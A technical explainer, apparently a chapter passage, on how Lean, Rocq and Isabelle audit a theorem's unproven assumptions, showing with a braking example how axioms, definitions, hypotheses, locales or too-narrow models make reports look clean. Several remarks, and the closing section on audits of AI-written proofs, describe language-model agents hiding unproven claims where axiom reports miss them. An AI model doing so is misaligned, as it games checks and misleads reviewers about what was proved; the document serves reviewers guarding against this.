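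The 8.16 search also follows a theorem's proof but not its statement, so it can miss a definition that occurs only in the statement. Version 9.2 extends the search to the types of axioms, but its changelog lists no such change for theorems, so this limit probably remains. A reviewer should read the statement and look up its definitions as well as running the command.

### From section variable to hypothesis

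The braking rate can also start as a section variable:

```coq
From Stdlib Require Import Lia.

Section Braking.
  Variable rate : nat.
  Variable rate_min : 8 <= rate.

  Theorem stops : 20 * 20 <= 2 * rate * 30.
  Proof. lia. Qed.

  Print Assumptions stops.
End Braking.

Print Assumptions stops.
```

As Coq's *proof mode* explains, every proof in the section starts with the section's variables available, so the linear arithmetic tactic `lia` can use `rate_min` even though the proof doesn't name it. The first `Print Assumptions` runs while the section is open and lists both `rate : nat` and `rate_min : 8 <= rate`.

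At `End Braking`, Rocq removes the two variables and adds them to the statement of every theorem that used them. The full statement of `stops` becomes:

```coq
forall rate : nat, 8 <= rate -> 20 * 20 <= 2 * rate * 30
```

The second `Print Assumptions` prints "Closed under the global context" because the minimum rate has become a hypothesis. Nobody has measured the brakes yet, and anyone can satisfy the hypothesis by picking a rate of 8.

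The theorem's text in the file doesn't change, so a reader who sees only the line beginning with `Theorem` will miss the new hypothesis, which `Check stops` displays. If the author had forgotten to open a section, Rocq would have treated the two variables as axioms, and they would have stayed in the report.

### From module parameter to definition

Larger projects often use module parameters instead. The author describes what a vehicle must provide and proves the theorem for any module that provides it:

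```coq
Module Type VEHICLE.
  Parameter rate : nat.
  Axiom rate_min : 8 <= rate.
End VEHICLE.

Module Stopping (V : VEHICLE).
  Theorem stops : 20 * 20 <= 2 * V.rate * 30.
  Proof. pose proof V.rate_min. lia. Qed.
  Print Assumptions stops.
End Stopping.
```

`Stopping` is what the Rocq manual calls a functor, a function from modules to modules. While it is open, the report lists `V.rate` and `V.rate_min` as axioms. (Debian's *bug_8532.v*, another of Coq's test files, runs the command on a parameter in the same position.)

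Closing the functor doesn't add a hypothesis to the theorem. Instead, the theorem becomes available only when somebody applies the functor to a particular vehicle:

```coq
Module Car.
  Definition rate := 8.
  Definition rate_min : 8 <= rate := le_n 8.
End Car.

Module CarStops := Stopping Car.
Print Assumptions CarStops.stops.
```

The library lemma `le_n 8` proves that 8 ≤ 8. The report for `CarStops.stops` is "Closed under the global context", and the theorem's statement has no hypothesis about the rate either. The 8 is now an ordinary definition inside `Car`. If `Car` had declared its rate and minimum as axioms, the report would have listed them as `Car.rate` and `Car.rate_min`. So the report for the same braking theorem can vary with the module the user supplies.

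### Known errors and their fixes

Modules have caused many of the command's documented errors. Coq's *Changes from V8.3pl2 to V8.3pl3* records that the command began to support sealed modules. Later, the command failed to look inside the implementations of modules nested in other modules, according to Debian's *module_bug7192.v*, a test in version 8.9. The test's presence suggests that the developers had fixed this error by then.

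The command has also listed axioms on which a theorem does not depend. In *Print Assumptions spuriously reports axioms from module types defined in another file* (2018), a user complained that Coq 8.8.1 did this, whereas 8.8.0 had correctly reported such theorems as closed. Developers made changes in response that September. An error of this kind wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't hide any assumptions.

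Version 9.2 fixed the search so that it no longer ignores the types of axioms. A very similar omission led to Lean's change #8842. Suppose an axiom states `within_limits`, and the definition of `within_limits` uses a second axiom for the limit. Before the fix, the report for a theorem proved directly from the first axiom would have omitted the second.

Missing proofs can also make a report incomplete. To save time, Rocq can check a file against imported files whose proofs it has not compiled. *Handle delayed opaque proofs in Print Assumptions* (ppedrot, 2021) fixed an error in the command for this mode, but the 8.16 code still treats a theorem with a missing proof as if it had no dependencies, so the report omits any axioms that proof uses. Coq's developers later added another test for this mode, Debian's *bug_16411.v*. The 9.2 interface in Rocq Prover's *package rocq-runtime* can distinguish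 an item without a dependency record from one with an empty record, so newer versions may handle missing proofs correctly. Running the command after a full build avoids the problem in any version.

Despite this history, some projects prefer `Print Assumptions` to `coqchk`, a separate program that rechecks compiled files and lists the axioms it finds. According to Brandenburg, in *CI*, Prosa, a library of proofs about real-time scheduling, switched because `coqchk` kept raising false alarms when Prosa's dependencies loaded the standard library. The false alarms blocked an upgrade to Coq 8.20. Prosa's automated build now runs `Print Assumptions` on each of its main theorems. The drawback is that the build no longer rechecks the compiled proofs. In an online discussion between Palmskog, Gilbert and Giarrusso (2023), in *Coq devs & plugin devs*, Palmskog suggested using a `coqchk` option that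 would limit the axiom report to a project's own code. Giarrusso asked whether the option would also let through libraries that fail `coqchk`.

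## How Isabelle records oracles and skipped proofs

Lean and Rocq find a theorem's assumptions by searching stored proofs. Isabelle normally discards its proofs, so its kernel instead keeps a record while it builds each theorem. The command `thm_oracles` displays part of that record. It lists skipped proofs and results from outside tools but not axioms, so a theorem with an empty report may still depend on axioms, unlike in Lean or Rocq.

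### How a theorem gets its record

In Isabelle, a theorem is a value in the programming language ML, and only the kernel can create one. In the kernel's source code, *Pure/thm.ML* (Paulson and Makarius), each theorem has a conclusion, a list of hypotheses and a derivation. The derivation contains separate lists of the oracles and named theorems used, and a full proof term if the user wants one.

The kernel updates these lists at every step. For example, the rule `implies_elim` takes a theorem "A implies B" and a theorem A, checks that the two A's match, and returns the theorem B. It also merges the oracle lists of the two input theorems. If the proof of A used an oracle, B's list includes that oracle, no matter which tactic called the rule. The kernel has no function for deleting an entry.

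When someone names a finished theorem, the kernel replaces the merged list with a link to the theorem's record. This avoids copying the same entries into thousands of later results. `thm_oracles` follows the links, so it also finds oracles that a theorem uses only through other theorems.

Isabelle can check several proofs at once, so a later proof may use a theorem whose own proof is still running. The kernel then records the missing proof as a promise. `thm_oracles` waits for all such proofs to finish. An older function, `peek_status`, doesn't wait. It returns three yes-or-no values that show whether it has found an oracle, an unfinished proof or a failed proof. If a proof is unfinished, a "no" for oracles may later become a "yes".

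### What an oracle is

The Isabelle implementation manual (2019) defines an oracle as a function that "produces axioms on the fly". The function is written in ML, takes some input and returns a proposition. The user registers it under a name, and the kernel supplies a version that returns the same proposition as a theorem. The kernel checks that the proposition is well formed, but not that it is true.

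Oracles let Isabelle use outside reasoning tools. An oracle might send a formula to a solver and return it as a theorem if the solver reports that it is valid. If the solver has a bug, the theorem may be false, but Isabelle records the oracle's name with that theorem and with everything proved from it.

### From `sorry` to a tag

Isabelle's placeholder, `sorry`, also uses an oracle. Makarius, in *Pure/skip_proof.ML*, registers an oracle called `skip_proof` whose function returns its input unchanged, so it turns any proposition into a theorem. When a user writes `sorry`, Isabelle does the following:

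1. It collects the assumptions that hold at that point in the proof.
2. It builds a proposition saying that these assumptions imply the current goal.
3. It passes the proposition to `skip_proof`, and the kernel returns it as a theorem with one entry in its oracle list.
4. It uses this theorem to close the goal, and the entry passes into the finished result.

Suppose a proof assumes that a pump is switched on and must show that it delivers at least 2 litres a second. A `sorry` at this point assumes only that the pump delivers at least 2 litres a second if it is on. The recorded proposition includes that condition, so it doesn't overstate what the author took for granted.

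This is the pump example in Isabelle, with one lemma unfinished:

```isabelle
theory Pump
  imports Main
begin

axiomatization pumpRate :: nat
  where pumpRate_min: "3 ≤ pumpRate"

lemma above_two: "2 ≤ pumpRate"
  sorry

theorem not_stalled: "1 ≤ pumpRate"
  using above_two by linarith

thm_oracles not_stalled

end
```

The command prints a list headed "oracles:" with the single entry `skip_proof`. As in Lean, the report shows that a proof is missing somewhere but doesn't name the lemma.

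### What changed in August 2019

Before `thm_oracles` existed, users had to write their own code to list the oracles a proof used. In a mailing-list thread with McLaughlin (2005) about theorem dependencies, John Matthews posted a program that extracted the oracle names from a proof. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, added the command on 17 August 2019 (wenzelm, 2019).

The same round of changes fixed an omission in the record. Isabelle groups types into type classes, each with its own operations and laws. Once someone proves that a type obeys the laws of a class, the type is an instance of that class, and every theorem about the class applies to it. The older kernel checked that a type was an instance by looking it up in a table, but did not add the proof behind the table entry to the new theorem's record. A user could therefore declare an instance with `sorry` and derive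 theorems from it that had no tag.

Makarius (2019), in *oracle/thm dependencies for class instantiations*, announced the fix with a small test theory:

| Part of the theory | What it does |
|---|---|
| `lemma any: "PROP any" sorry` | Asserts every proposition, without proof |
| `class unit` | Describes types in which every element equals a fixed element `U` |
| `instance u1 :: unit sorry` | Declares that the type `u1` belongs to the class, and skips the proof |
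| `instance u2 :: unit by (rule any)` | Declares the same of the type `u2`, and cites `any` as the proof |
| `eq1` and `eq2` | Prove that any two elements of `u1`, or of `u2`, are equal |

Only the two instance declarations restrict `u1` and `u2` to a single element each. The proofs of `eq1` and `eq2` use the class law to show that x and y both equal `U`, so x equals y. These proofs look complete but depend on skipped proofs, `eq1` through its instance declaration and `eq2` through an instance declaration that cites an unproven lemma. Since the change, `thm_oracles` reports `skip_proof` for both.

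The kernel now tracks the class conditions on a theorem's types and proves them with a small formal proof, which adds the type-class instance's record of oracles to the theorem's own. In earlier versions, an oracle check could miss a skipped instance proof. Makarius reported that the change slowed Isabelle by only 2 to 10 percent. He traced the unfinished work back to his own type-class code of 1994, Paulson's oracles of 1996 and Berghofer's proof terms of 2001. He wrote that the developers could now "officially claim" that the kernel tracked oracles.

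### Why the report may show only a name

An entry in the report can include the proposition that the oracle asserted, but only if Isabelle was recording enough detail at the time. A setting called `Proofterm.proofs` controls this. The kernel source from before the change has three levels:

| Level | Oracle names | Asserted propositions | Full proof terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
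| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lower levels presumably exist to save memory, since a large library has many proofs. A change to Isabelle (2019), made on the day of the announcement, made the proposition optional in each oracle entry. What Isabelle records depends on the level when the oracle runs, so someone who raises the level after loading a finished library has to rerun the library's proofs to see what they assumed. This is why Makarius set the level to 1 at the start of his test theory.

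At level 0, all the skipped proofs behind a theorem produce identical entries, which the kernel merges, so the report looks the same whether the theorem has one skipped proof or fifty. Newer versions have probably improved on this, because the definition Méric quoted in a later mailing-list question adds a source position to each oracle's name.

### Axioms do not appear

The `thm_oracles` command does not list axioms declared with `axiomatization`. In the pump example, `above_two` follows from `pumpRate_min`, so its author can replace `sorry` with a real proof:

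```isabelle
lemma above_two: "2 ≤ pumpRate"
  using pumpRate_min by linarith
```

The report for `not_stalled` is now empty, although the theorem depends on an unproven claim about the pump. Lean and Rocq would list `pumpRate_min`. The author could also have emptied the report without proving anything, by deleting the lemma and declaring `above_two` as a second axiom.

According to the manual, an oracle is logically a case of the axiom rule, but the kernel records each use of an oracle with a tag. In Isabelle's source code, when a proof uses an oracle, the kernel starts the new theorem's oracle list with that oracle. When a proof uses an axiom, the list starts empty, and the kernel records the axiom's name only in the proof term, which it discards below level 2. The function behind `thm_oracles` reads only the oracle lists.

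Isabelle deliberately treated axioms and oracles differently. According to an older edition of its implementation manual, users could trace the use of axioms, while the system always recorded the use of oracles. The manual also advises users to keep axioms to a minimum, typically for setting up a logic. Under that convention, a reader would learn little from a list of axioms, as with Lean's three standard axioms. The convention doesn't help with a file in which a language model has declared a braking rate as an axiom.

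A reviewer has several ways to look for axioms:

| Method | What it finds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Search the theory files for `axiomatization` | Axioms declared with that command | Misses axioms that ML code adds |
| Call the kernel function `axioms_of` on each theory | Every axiom the theory adds | Doesn't show which theorems use them |
| Print the proof term with `prf` or `full_prf` | Axioms that the proof uses | Needs a version of the library built with proof terms |

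The text search is the easiest, and in a small project it may be enough. It has to cover every imported theory outside the standard library. The second method is more thorough but produces more clutter, because Isabelle stores the equations behind ordinary definitions as axioms too. (A very early version of Isabelle printed each theory's additional axioms and its oracles together, through the command `print_theory`.)

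Only the third method, which resembles Lean's search, ties an axiom to a particular theorem. The March 2025 Isabelle reference manual says this method requires a prebuilt library such as HOL-Proofs, and the implementation manual from the same month still treats proof terms as optional. Proof terms can be very large, and in 2019 Makarius was still having trouble exporting them for Isabelle's main library. A proof term also refers to earlier theorems by name, so the reviewer has to look inside those theorems too.

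An engineer who wants a claim about the pump to appear in the output of `thm_oracles` can introduce it through an oracle instead of an axiom. An oracle called `pump_datasheet` that returns only the proposition `3 ≤ pumpRate` would assume exactly as much as the axiom does, and `thm_oracles` would list it for every theorem that depends on it.

Like `#print axioms`, the command leaves out hypotheses. When Isabelle prints a theorem, it normally shows only the hypotheses that the surrounding context doesn't already include. The `show_hyps` setting makes it print them all.

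### Separate fields in HOL4

HOL4, a proof assistant with a similar kernel design, attaches a tag to each theorem with one field for oracles and another for axioms. HOL's *mk_oracle_thm*, a page of its reference manual, demonstrates the oracle field by deliberately proving something false. The user creates an oracle called `SimonSays` and has it assert that every proposition is true. One ordinary inference then gives a theorem that says "false", which HOL4 prints like this:

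```
[oracles: SimonSays] [axioms: ] [] |- F
```

The empty brackets before the turnstile `|-` are for hypotheses, and `F` means "false". The user then creates a second oracle, `Serena`, uses it to assert a trivial truth, and joins the two theorems with "and". The resulting theorem is tagged with both oracles. Nobody can remove a tag from a theorem, so the source of the contradiction stays on record no matter how long the later proof is.

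HOL4 displays the tags only when a setting is on, and HOL's *show_tags* illustrates the difference. With the setting off, a theorem that asserts "false" without proof looks like any other theorem. With it on, that theorem's oracle field contains `MK_THM`, the name of the function that created the theorem, while a properly proved library theorem has both fields empty.

HOL4 can use the axiom field to show what `thm_oracles` omits. Relying on that field alone may still be unwise, since HOL4 lecture slides from the Stockholm university KTH warn that axioms are hard to keep track of. The slides recommend definitions instead of axioms, and mention automatic tags only for oracles.

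### Tags on theorems with complete proofs

Isabelle accepts `sorry` only in an interactive session or when the `quick_and_dirty` option is on, so an ordinary build fails if it reaches a `sorry`. People turn the option on to build unfinished projects.

The option has a side effect. When a user defines a data type or a recursive function, Isabelle normally constructs it from simpler parts and proves that the construction works. With `quick_and_dirty` on, it skips some of these internal proofs to save time, using the same `skip_proof` oracle. Consider a pump whose rate is the same at every hour:

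```isabelle
fun flow :: "nat ⇒ nat" where
  "flow hour = 3"

theorem steady: "flow 5 = flow 7"
  by simp
```

`steady` can get the tag even though its author skipped no proofs. Its proof uses the equation `flow hour = 3`, which Isabelle derives from its construction of `flow`. If Isabelle skipped a proof in that construction, `steady` gets the tag. The same file can produce no tag in an interactive session with the option off. Rebuilding with the option off removes the false alarms and stops at any genuine `sorry`.

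A project can also make its build check for skipped proofs, using a function called `has_skip_proof`:

```isabelle
ML ‹
  if Thm_Deps.has_skip_proof [@{thm not_stalled}]
  then error "not_stalled depends on a skipped proof"
  else ()
›
```

This check is useful even with `quick_and_dirty` off. The code that defines the `skip_proof` oracle doesn't test that option, so ML code inside a theory can presumably call the oracle directly during an ordinary build. The function detects only `skip_proof`. To forbid all oracles, a project can call `all_oracles`, which returns the whole list, and stop the build unless the list is empty. Neither check detects new axioms.

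The Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed online collection of Isabelle proofs, forbids `sorry`, which skips a proof, and `smt_oracle`, which accepts a solver's answer without a checked proof (*Entry Submission* page). An automatic style checker catches most violations. The mandatory rules don't mention `axiomatization`, so referees have to notice when an entry assumes its main claim as an axiom.

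## One modelling assumption written six ways, and which reports show it

The braking proof depends on the unmeasured claim that the vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². An author can write that claim in at least six ways. The Lean and Rocq reports reveal it in two of them, and Isabelle's report gives a sign of it in only one.

### The calculation

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). From 20 m/s at 8 m/s², that is 400/16 = 25 m, so the vehicle stops 5 m short of an obstacle 30 m ahead.

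If the brakes slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², it needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop. After 30 m, the square of its speed is still 400 − 2 × 4 × 30 = 160, so it hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s. The proof is still valid because it establishes only what follows from the assumed braking rate of 8 m/s².

To avoid fractions, the code below uses the same condition as the Rocq examples, v² ≤ 2bd. With these numbers it becomes 400 ≤ 60b, which holds when the rate b is at least 6⅔ m/s². Rates are whole numbers, and the Lean tactic `omega` proves linear facts about whole numbers. Each version is a separate file.

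### An axiom

```lean
axiom rate : Nat
axiom rate_min : 8 ≤ rate

theorem stops : 20 * 20 ≤ 2 * rate * 30 := by
  have h := rate_min
  omega
```

Lean's `#print axioms stops` lists `rate` and `rate_min`. It may also list some of Lean's standard axioms.

Rocq's `Print Assumptions` lists the same two items with their types, so its output includes the 8. Isabelle's `thm_oracles` prints an empty list because the kernel tags oracles but not axioms.

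If the true rate is 4, `rate_min` is false for the vehicle, but the Lean or Rocq report at least lists its name, so a reader can look it up.

### A placeholder

```lean
axiom rate : Nat
theorem rate_min : 8 ≤ rate := sorry
```

The theorem `stops` is unchanged. Lean now lists `rate` and `sorryAx`, so its report no longer names the claim about the brakes. Rocq prints the same output as it did for the axiom, because `Admitted` turns the lemma into an axiom. Isabelle prints `skip_proof`.

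Here no proof can replace the placeholder, because nothing else in the file restricts `rate`, which could just as well be 4. The only way to remove the `sorry` is to put the assumption into another form. The easiest is to define `rate` as 8, after which Lean can prove `rate_min` immediately. The report would then be clean, even though nobody had tested the brakes. A language model told to remove every `sorry` could easily make this change in good faith.

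### A hypothesis

```lean
theorem stops (rate : Nat) (rate_min : 8 ≤ rate) :
    20 * 20 ≤ 2 * rate * 30 := by
  omega
```

None of the three reports includes the braking rate. Lean lists at most its standard axioms, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context", and Isabelle's list is empty. The reports are correct because the theorem is only that a vehicle stops in time *if* it brakes at 8 m/s² or more, and proving this requires no unproven facts about any vehicle.

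The theorem is therefore true even if every car brakes at 4 m/s². It doesn't apply to those cars, because applying it to one would require a proof that 8 ≤ 4. The assumption appears in the theorem's statement, so anyone who applies the theorem has to account for it.

### A record field, type class or locale

A real vehicle model might have thirty hypotheses, which would be tedious to repeat in every theorem. Authors therefore bundle them into a record, which Lean calls a structure:

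```lean
structure Vehicle where
  rate : Nat
  rate_min : 8 ≤ rate

theorem stops (v : Vehicle) : 20 * 20 ≤ 2 * v.rate * 30 := by
  have h := v.rate_min
  omega
```

To build a `Vehicle`, someone has to supply a rate and a proof that it is at least 8. This is logically the same as the hypothesis, so the reports are clean for the same reason. But the 8 no longer appears in the theorem's statement. The theorem is about every `Vehicle`, which sounds general, and a reader has to look up the record to learn that it excludes cars with weak brakes.

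A type class hides the assumption a little further. It is a record that Lean fills in automatically:

```lean
class Brakes (V : Type) where
  rate : V → Nat
  rate_min : ∀ v, 8 ≤ rate v

theorem stops {V : Type} [Brakes V] (v : V) :
    20 * 20 ≤ 2 * Brakes.rate v * 30 := by
  have h := Brakes.rate_min v
  omega
```

Because the record is in square brackets, Lean searches for it automatically whenever someone uses the theorem. According to Lean's manual, Lean interprets a theorem's statement using the type class instances in the current file and its imports. So the instance that gives a particular car its rate of 8 may be in an imported file, and the line that applies `stops` to that car doesn't have to mention it.

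Isabelle's counterpart to the record is the locale, a named context with its own parameters and assumptions. Kammüller, Wenzel and Paulson (1999), in *Locales*, compared it to Coq's sections. The braking assumption would look like this:

```isabelle
locale vehicle =
  fixes rate :: nat
  assumes rate_min: "8 ≤ rate"
begin

theorem stops: "20 * 20 ≤ 2 * rate * 30"
  using rate_min by linarith

end
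```

Inside the locale, the theorem's text contains no condition. Outside the locale, Isabelle adds one, so the theorem becomes an implication from `vehicle rate` to the inequality. Paulson (2022), in *Type classes versus locales*, explains that a locale is logically just a predicate symbol, with special support in Isabelle for its syntax, assumptions and theorems. Here the predicate `vehicle` is true of a number if it is at least 8. The assumption is an ordinary hypothesis, so `thm_oracles` doesn't list it.

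### A definition

```lean
def rate : Nat := 8

theorem stops : 20 * 20 ≤ 2 * rate * 30 := by
  decide
```

The tactic `decide` works out both sides and compares them. All three reports are clean, as Rocq's was for the same definition earlier, because definitions are only abbreviations. *The Isabelle/Isar Reference Manual* (Wenzel, 2025) describes them as abbreviations within the logic. Replacing `rate` with 8 throughout turns the theorem into a fact of arithmetic that holds whatever any car can do. The proof assistant HOL Light treats definitions the same way. Its function for listing axioms normally returns just three (infinity, choice and extensionality), and its documentation says that new definitions are always safe and don't count as true axioms.

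They are safe only for the logic. If the real brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², no line in this file is false, because `rate` is a name for the number 8 and only the reader connects that name to a car.

### A model in which the vehicle cannot collide

In the sixth form, the author chooses the states or the safety property so that a collision never shows up. For example, the type of positions may be too small:

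```lean
structure State where
  position : Fin 30
  speed : Nat

theorem never_collides (s : State) : s.position.val < 30 :=
  s.position.isLt
```

`Fin 30` is Lean's type of whole numbers from 0 to 29. An author might choose it because the road up to the obstacle is 30 m long. The model then has no state for a vehicle at position 30, so every state is safe by construction, and the proof mentions neither brakes nor speed. Any rule for moving the vehicle also has to return a position below 30, whatever the speed. If the author uses Lean's ordinary addition for this type, which wraps around, a vehicle that drives past position 29 reappears at 0.

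The safety property can fail in a similar way even if the states are fine. In the next file the car has no brakes and travels at a steady 20 m/s:

```lean
def position (second : Nat) : Nat := 20 * second
def Collides (second : Nat) : Prop := position second = 30

theorem safe (second : Nat) : ¬ Collides second := by
  unfold Collides position
  omega
```

The model records the car's position once a second, at 0 m, 20 m, 40 m and so on. It counts a collision only if a recorded position is exactly 30 m, which never happens. Lean accepts the proof, although a real car travelling at 20 m/s would hit the obstacle after a second and a half. Defining a collision as `30 ≤ position second` would have exposed the problem, since the car is at 40 m after two seconds.

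These theorems don't use any claim about the braking rate, so they contain no false claim about it. Instead, the author has in effect assumed that the car never hits the obstacle, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

### What the reports print

The table compares the six versions. Its entries are based on each command's documented behaviour, not on test runs, and omit Lean's standard axioms.

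| The assumption as | Lean, `#print axioms` | Rocq, `Print Assumptions` | Isabelle, `thm_oracles` | Where the 8 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Axiom | `rate`, `rate_min` | `rate : nat`, `rate_min : 8 <= rate` | Nothing | The axiom's type |
| 2. Placeholder | `rate`, `sorryAx` | `rate : nat`, `rate_min : 8 <= rate` | `skip_proof` | The unproven lemma's statement |
| 3. Hypothesis | Nothing | "Closed under the global context" | Nothing | The theorem's statement |
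| 4. Record field, type class or locale | Nothing | "Closed under the global context" | Nothing | The definition of the record, class or locale |
| 5. Definition | Nothing | "Closed under the global context" | Nothing | The definition's body |
| 6. States or property that exclude a collision | Nothing | "Closed under the global context" | Nothing | Nowhere |

In the Lean and Rocq columns, a report lists items that somebody declared without a proof, but not the content of definitions and statements. Isabelle's report is narrower still, because it leaves out axioms. The Lean and Rocq rule suits mathematicians, who mostly want to know whether a proof is complete, but it suits a safety reviewer less well, because the same unmeasured 8 can produce two entries in Lean or none, depending on how the author writes it.

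Only Rocq prints the number itself, and only for the first two forms.

### Hypotheses that nothing satisfies

A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is true but useless, because there is nothing it applies to. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. Suppose one hypothesis comes from a test with worn brakes and another from the manufacturer's specification:

```lean
theorem stops (rate : Nat) (worn : rate ≤ 4) (spec : 8 ≤ rate) :
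    20 * 20 ≤ 2 * rate * 1 := by omega
```

This says that a car travelling at 20 m/s stops within one metre, which would actually require braking at 200 m/s². The proof succeeds because the hypotheses require a number to be both at most 4 and at least 8. `omega` derives a contradiction from them, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The report still shows nothing wrong.

The contradiction is easy to see here, but it often isn't. Suppose a function `speed` gives a car's speed as a natural number in each second, with these two conditions:

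- `speed 0 = 20`
- `∀ t, speed (t + 1) + 8 = speed t`

The second condition makes the car lose 8 m/s every second and doesn't allow for it stopping, an omission that is easy to miss. The speeds are 20, 12 and 4, and the next would have to be a natural number that equals 4 when 8 is added to it. No function satisfies both hypotheses, so every theorem that assumes them is vacuous, including theorems about the first second, when the model still looks sensible.

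Wenzel (2025), in *The Isabelle/Isar Implementation*, defines a type class called `empty`, which requires any two elements of a type to be different, even an element and itself. Types in Isabelle always have elements, so no type belongs to the class. Inside the class, a one-line proof establishes `False`. The logic remains consistent because the kernel attaches a hidden condition to the theorem, namely that some type belongs to the class. Wenzel comments that this is only the familiar principle that anything follows from a falsehood, and "not a collapse of the logical framework".

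### Axioms or hypotheses?

The same contradiction does much more damage as a pair of axioms, because someone could then use them to prove anything in any file that imports them, even statements that have nothing to do with cars. This is the usual argument for writing assumptions as hypotheses.

Fleuriot makes this argument in the *Automated Reasoning* lecture slides on Isabelle, under the heading "Axiomatic Extensions Considered Harmful". His example declares a type of sets and an axiom that, for every property, there is a set of exactly the things that have it. If the property is "is not a member of itself", the axiom provides a set that is a member of itself exactly when it isn't, and `False` follows. Fleuriot recommends locales instead, because they let people reason from axioms without adding them to the logic.

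An axiom can also clash with something its author never thought about. In Lean's manual, the example is a principle called parametricity. Roughly, it says that a function that works on lists of every type can't behave differently for different types. So it shouldn't matter whether someone changes the elements of a list before or after applying the function. The principle is useful for reasoning about some programming languages, but Lean's standard axioms contradict it. They allow a function that empties any list of natural numbers and leaves all other lists alone. Take a list with one element of some other type, and a rule that changes that element to 42:

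1. Changing the element first gives the list [42], which the function then empties.
2. Applying the function first leaves the list alone, and changing the element then gives [42].

Parametricity says the two results are equal, so adding it as an axiom makes the empty list equal to [42].

In the Isabelle reference manual, Wenzel writes that axioms about a new type must at least have a non-empty model, meaning some mathematical structure that satisfies them. Whoever adds them must also show that they can coexist with other ways of introducing types, including extensions that other people may have made. Few engineers writing down a braking rate would attempt this. For a simple lower bound on an otherwise unspecified number, the risk of contradiction is small, because a number such as 8 satisfies it. The risk grows as the axioms describe motion, as with the speeds above.

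Axioms also have practical drawbacks. Lean can't generate code for an axiom, so the author can't run any function that computes with an axiomatic `rate`, and can't simulate the car using the same model as the proof. The axiom `rate_min` doesn't cause this problem, because the compiler ignores proofs. An axiom also describes a single vehicle. If the assumption is a hypothesis instead, a manufacturer can use the same theorem for each car in its range.

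The advantage of axioms is that, in Lean and Rocq, the report for a theorem lists every axiom it depends on, however long the chain of lemmas in between. A hypothesis is visible only in the theorem's statement, and later theorems may not state it. As with the Rocq module `Car`, if a car's definition sets the rate to 8, a later theorem about that car has a statement and a report that both look unconditional. Lean's manual also recommends axioms for exploring the consequences of an idea before taking the time to build a model or write a proof, as engineers often do at the start of a project.

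The case for declaring an axiom is much weaker in Isabelle, because the axiom risks inconsistency and still doesn't appear in the report. A locale is the better choice there, or an oracle if the claim has to appear in the report.

In Lean and Rocq, a project can get most of both benefits by proving the general theorem with a hypothesis and declaring axioms only for the particular car. After the hypothesis version of `stops`, the file would continue:

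```lean
axiom carRate : Nat
axiom carRate_min : 8 ≤ carRate

theorem car_stops : 20 * 20 ≤ 2 * carRate * 30 :=
  stops carRate carRate_min
```

The report for `stops` is clean, and the report for `car_stops` lists both axioms. If the author keeps the last part in a separate file, other files can import the general theorem without the axioms. For a safety proof this arrangement seems best, because the claim about the real car appears once, under its own name, in the report that a reviewer is most likely to read. It depends on the author's cooperation, since Lean also lets a language model write `def carRate : Nat := 8` instead.

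### Recovering the hidden forms

**Printing a theorem's full statement** shows its hypotheses, including those that came from a surrounding section or locale. The commands are `#check stops` in Lean, `Check stops` in Rocq and `thm stops` in Isabelle.

If the statement mentions a record, class or locale, the reader has to print that as well. In Lean, `#print Vehicle` lists the fields and their types. In Isabelle, `thm vehicle_def` prints the definition of the predicate, where `vehicle ?rate` means `8 ≤ ?rate`.

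Looking up one definition may not reveal every assumption. Fleuriot defines a locale of finite graphs and then extends it to graphs with weights. The extended locale's definition states the new assumption about weights but refers to the earlier ones only by the name `finitegraph`. Similarly, if someone extended `vehicle` to a locale for lorries, its definition would contain the name `vehicle` but not the number 8. The reader has to keep looking up definitions until no unfamiliar names are left.

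**Listing definitions** finds the rate when it is a number inside one. Rocq's `Print All Dependencies` does this for a particular theorem, but its output is long. A quicker first look is possible with Rocq's `Search` command, which can filter by kind and type. If the file is called `Braking.v`, the following lists its definitions that are natural numbers or functions returning them:

```coq
Search is:Definition headconcl:nat in Braking.
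```

A definition such as `rate : nat` would appear in this command's output, and `Print rate` then shows its value. The command searches the whole file, so some results may be unrelated to the theorem.

In *Something like `#print dependencies my_theorem`?*, Colboubrani (2025) asked for a Lean command that lists the named theorems a theorem depends on. He had been tracing them by hand, printing one proof after another. A short program can list the definitions a theorem depends on by running the same search as `#print axioms` but collecting definitions instead of axioms.

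In Isabelle, the equations behind definitions clutter the output of `axioms_of`, but the reviewer wants them here because one of them, `rate ≡ 8`, is the modelling assumption.

**Constructing an instance** shows that a set of assumptions isn't contradictory. In a mailing-list thread that Munroe started, Isabelle contributor Florian Haftmann wrote that locale assumptions can state anything because they are only hypothetical, and that the important question is whether someone can give an interpretation that satisfies them. Isabelle's `interpretation` command requires the user to prove that the interpretation does so. Fleuriot satisfies his graph locale with a single vertex that has an edge to itself.

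For the Lean record, an instance takes one line:

```lean
def car : Vehicle := { rate := 8, rate_min := Nat.le_refl 8 }
```

The library lemma `Nat.le_refl 8` proves that 8 ≤ 8. If the record also required a rate of at most 4, nobody could complete this line with a real proof. Someone could still write `sorry` in its place, so a reviewer should also run `#print axioms car`.

An instance proves little beyond the consistency of the assumptions. This one uses the same invented 8 as the theorem, so it doesn't show that 8 is realistic. An unrealistic instance may also fail to reveal that the model is too narrow. If the assumptions forced the car's speed to be zero, a parked car would satisfy them, but the theorem would apply only to parked cars. The instance should therefore resemble the vehicle the proof is meant for, at the speed that matters.

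None of this reliably exposes the sixth form. A list of definitions may include `Collides` or `position`, but the reader has to notice what is wrong with them. Two experiments help. The first is to try to write down a state in which the car has hit the obstacle. This is impossible with `Fin 30`, which shows that the states are too restricted. The second is to weaken the brakes and see whether the proof still works. In the first five forms, changing the braking rate from 8 to 4 makes the proof fail, because 400 is more than 60 × 4 = 240. The collision theorems in the sixth form have no braking rate to change, and one of them is about a car that never brakes.

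## What audits of AI-written proofs have found

AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, sometimes put unproven claims where an axiom report won't list them. The fullest record of this comes from *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*. Agents wrote all the Lean code in that project, while people set the goals and decided what to do when the code did not match the published mathematics. The proof took 63 days, and the final library has 126,367 lines. The developers published the project's history, so readers can see what the agents assumed and when.

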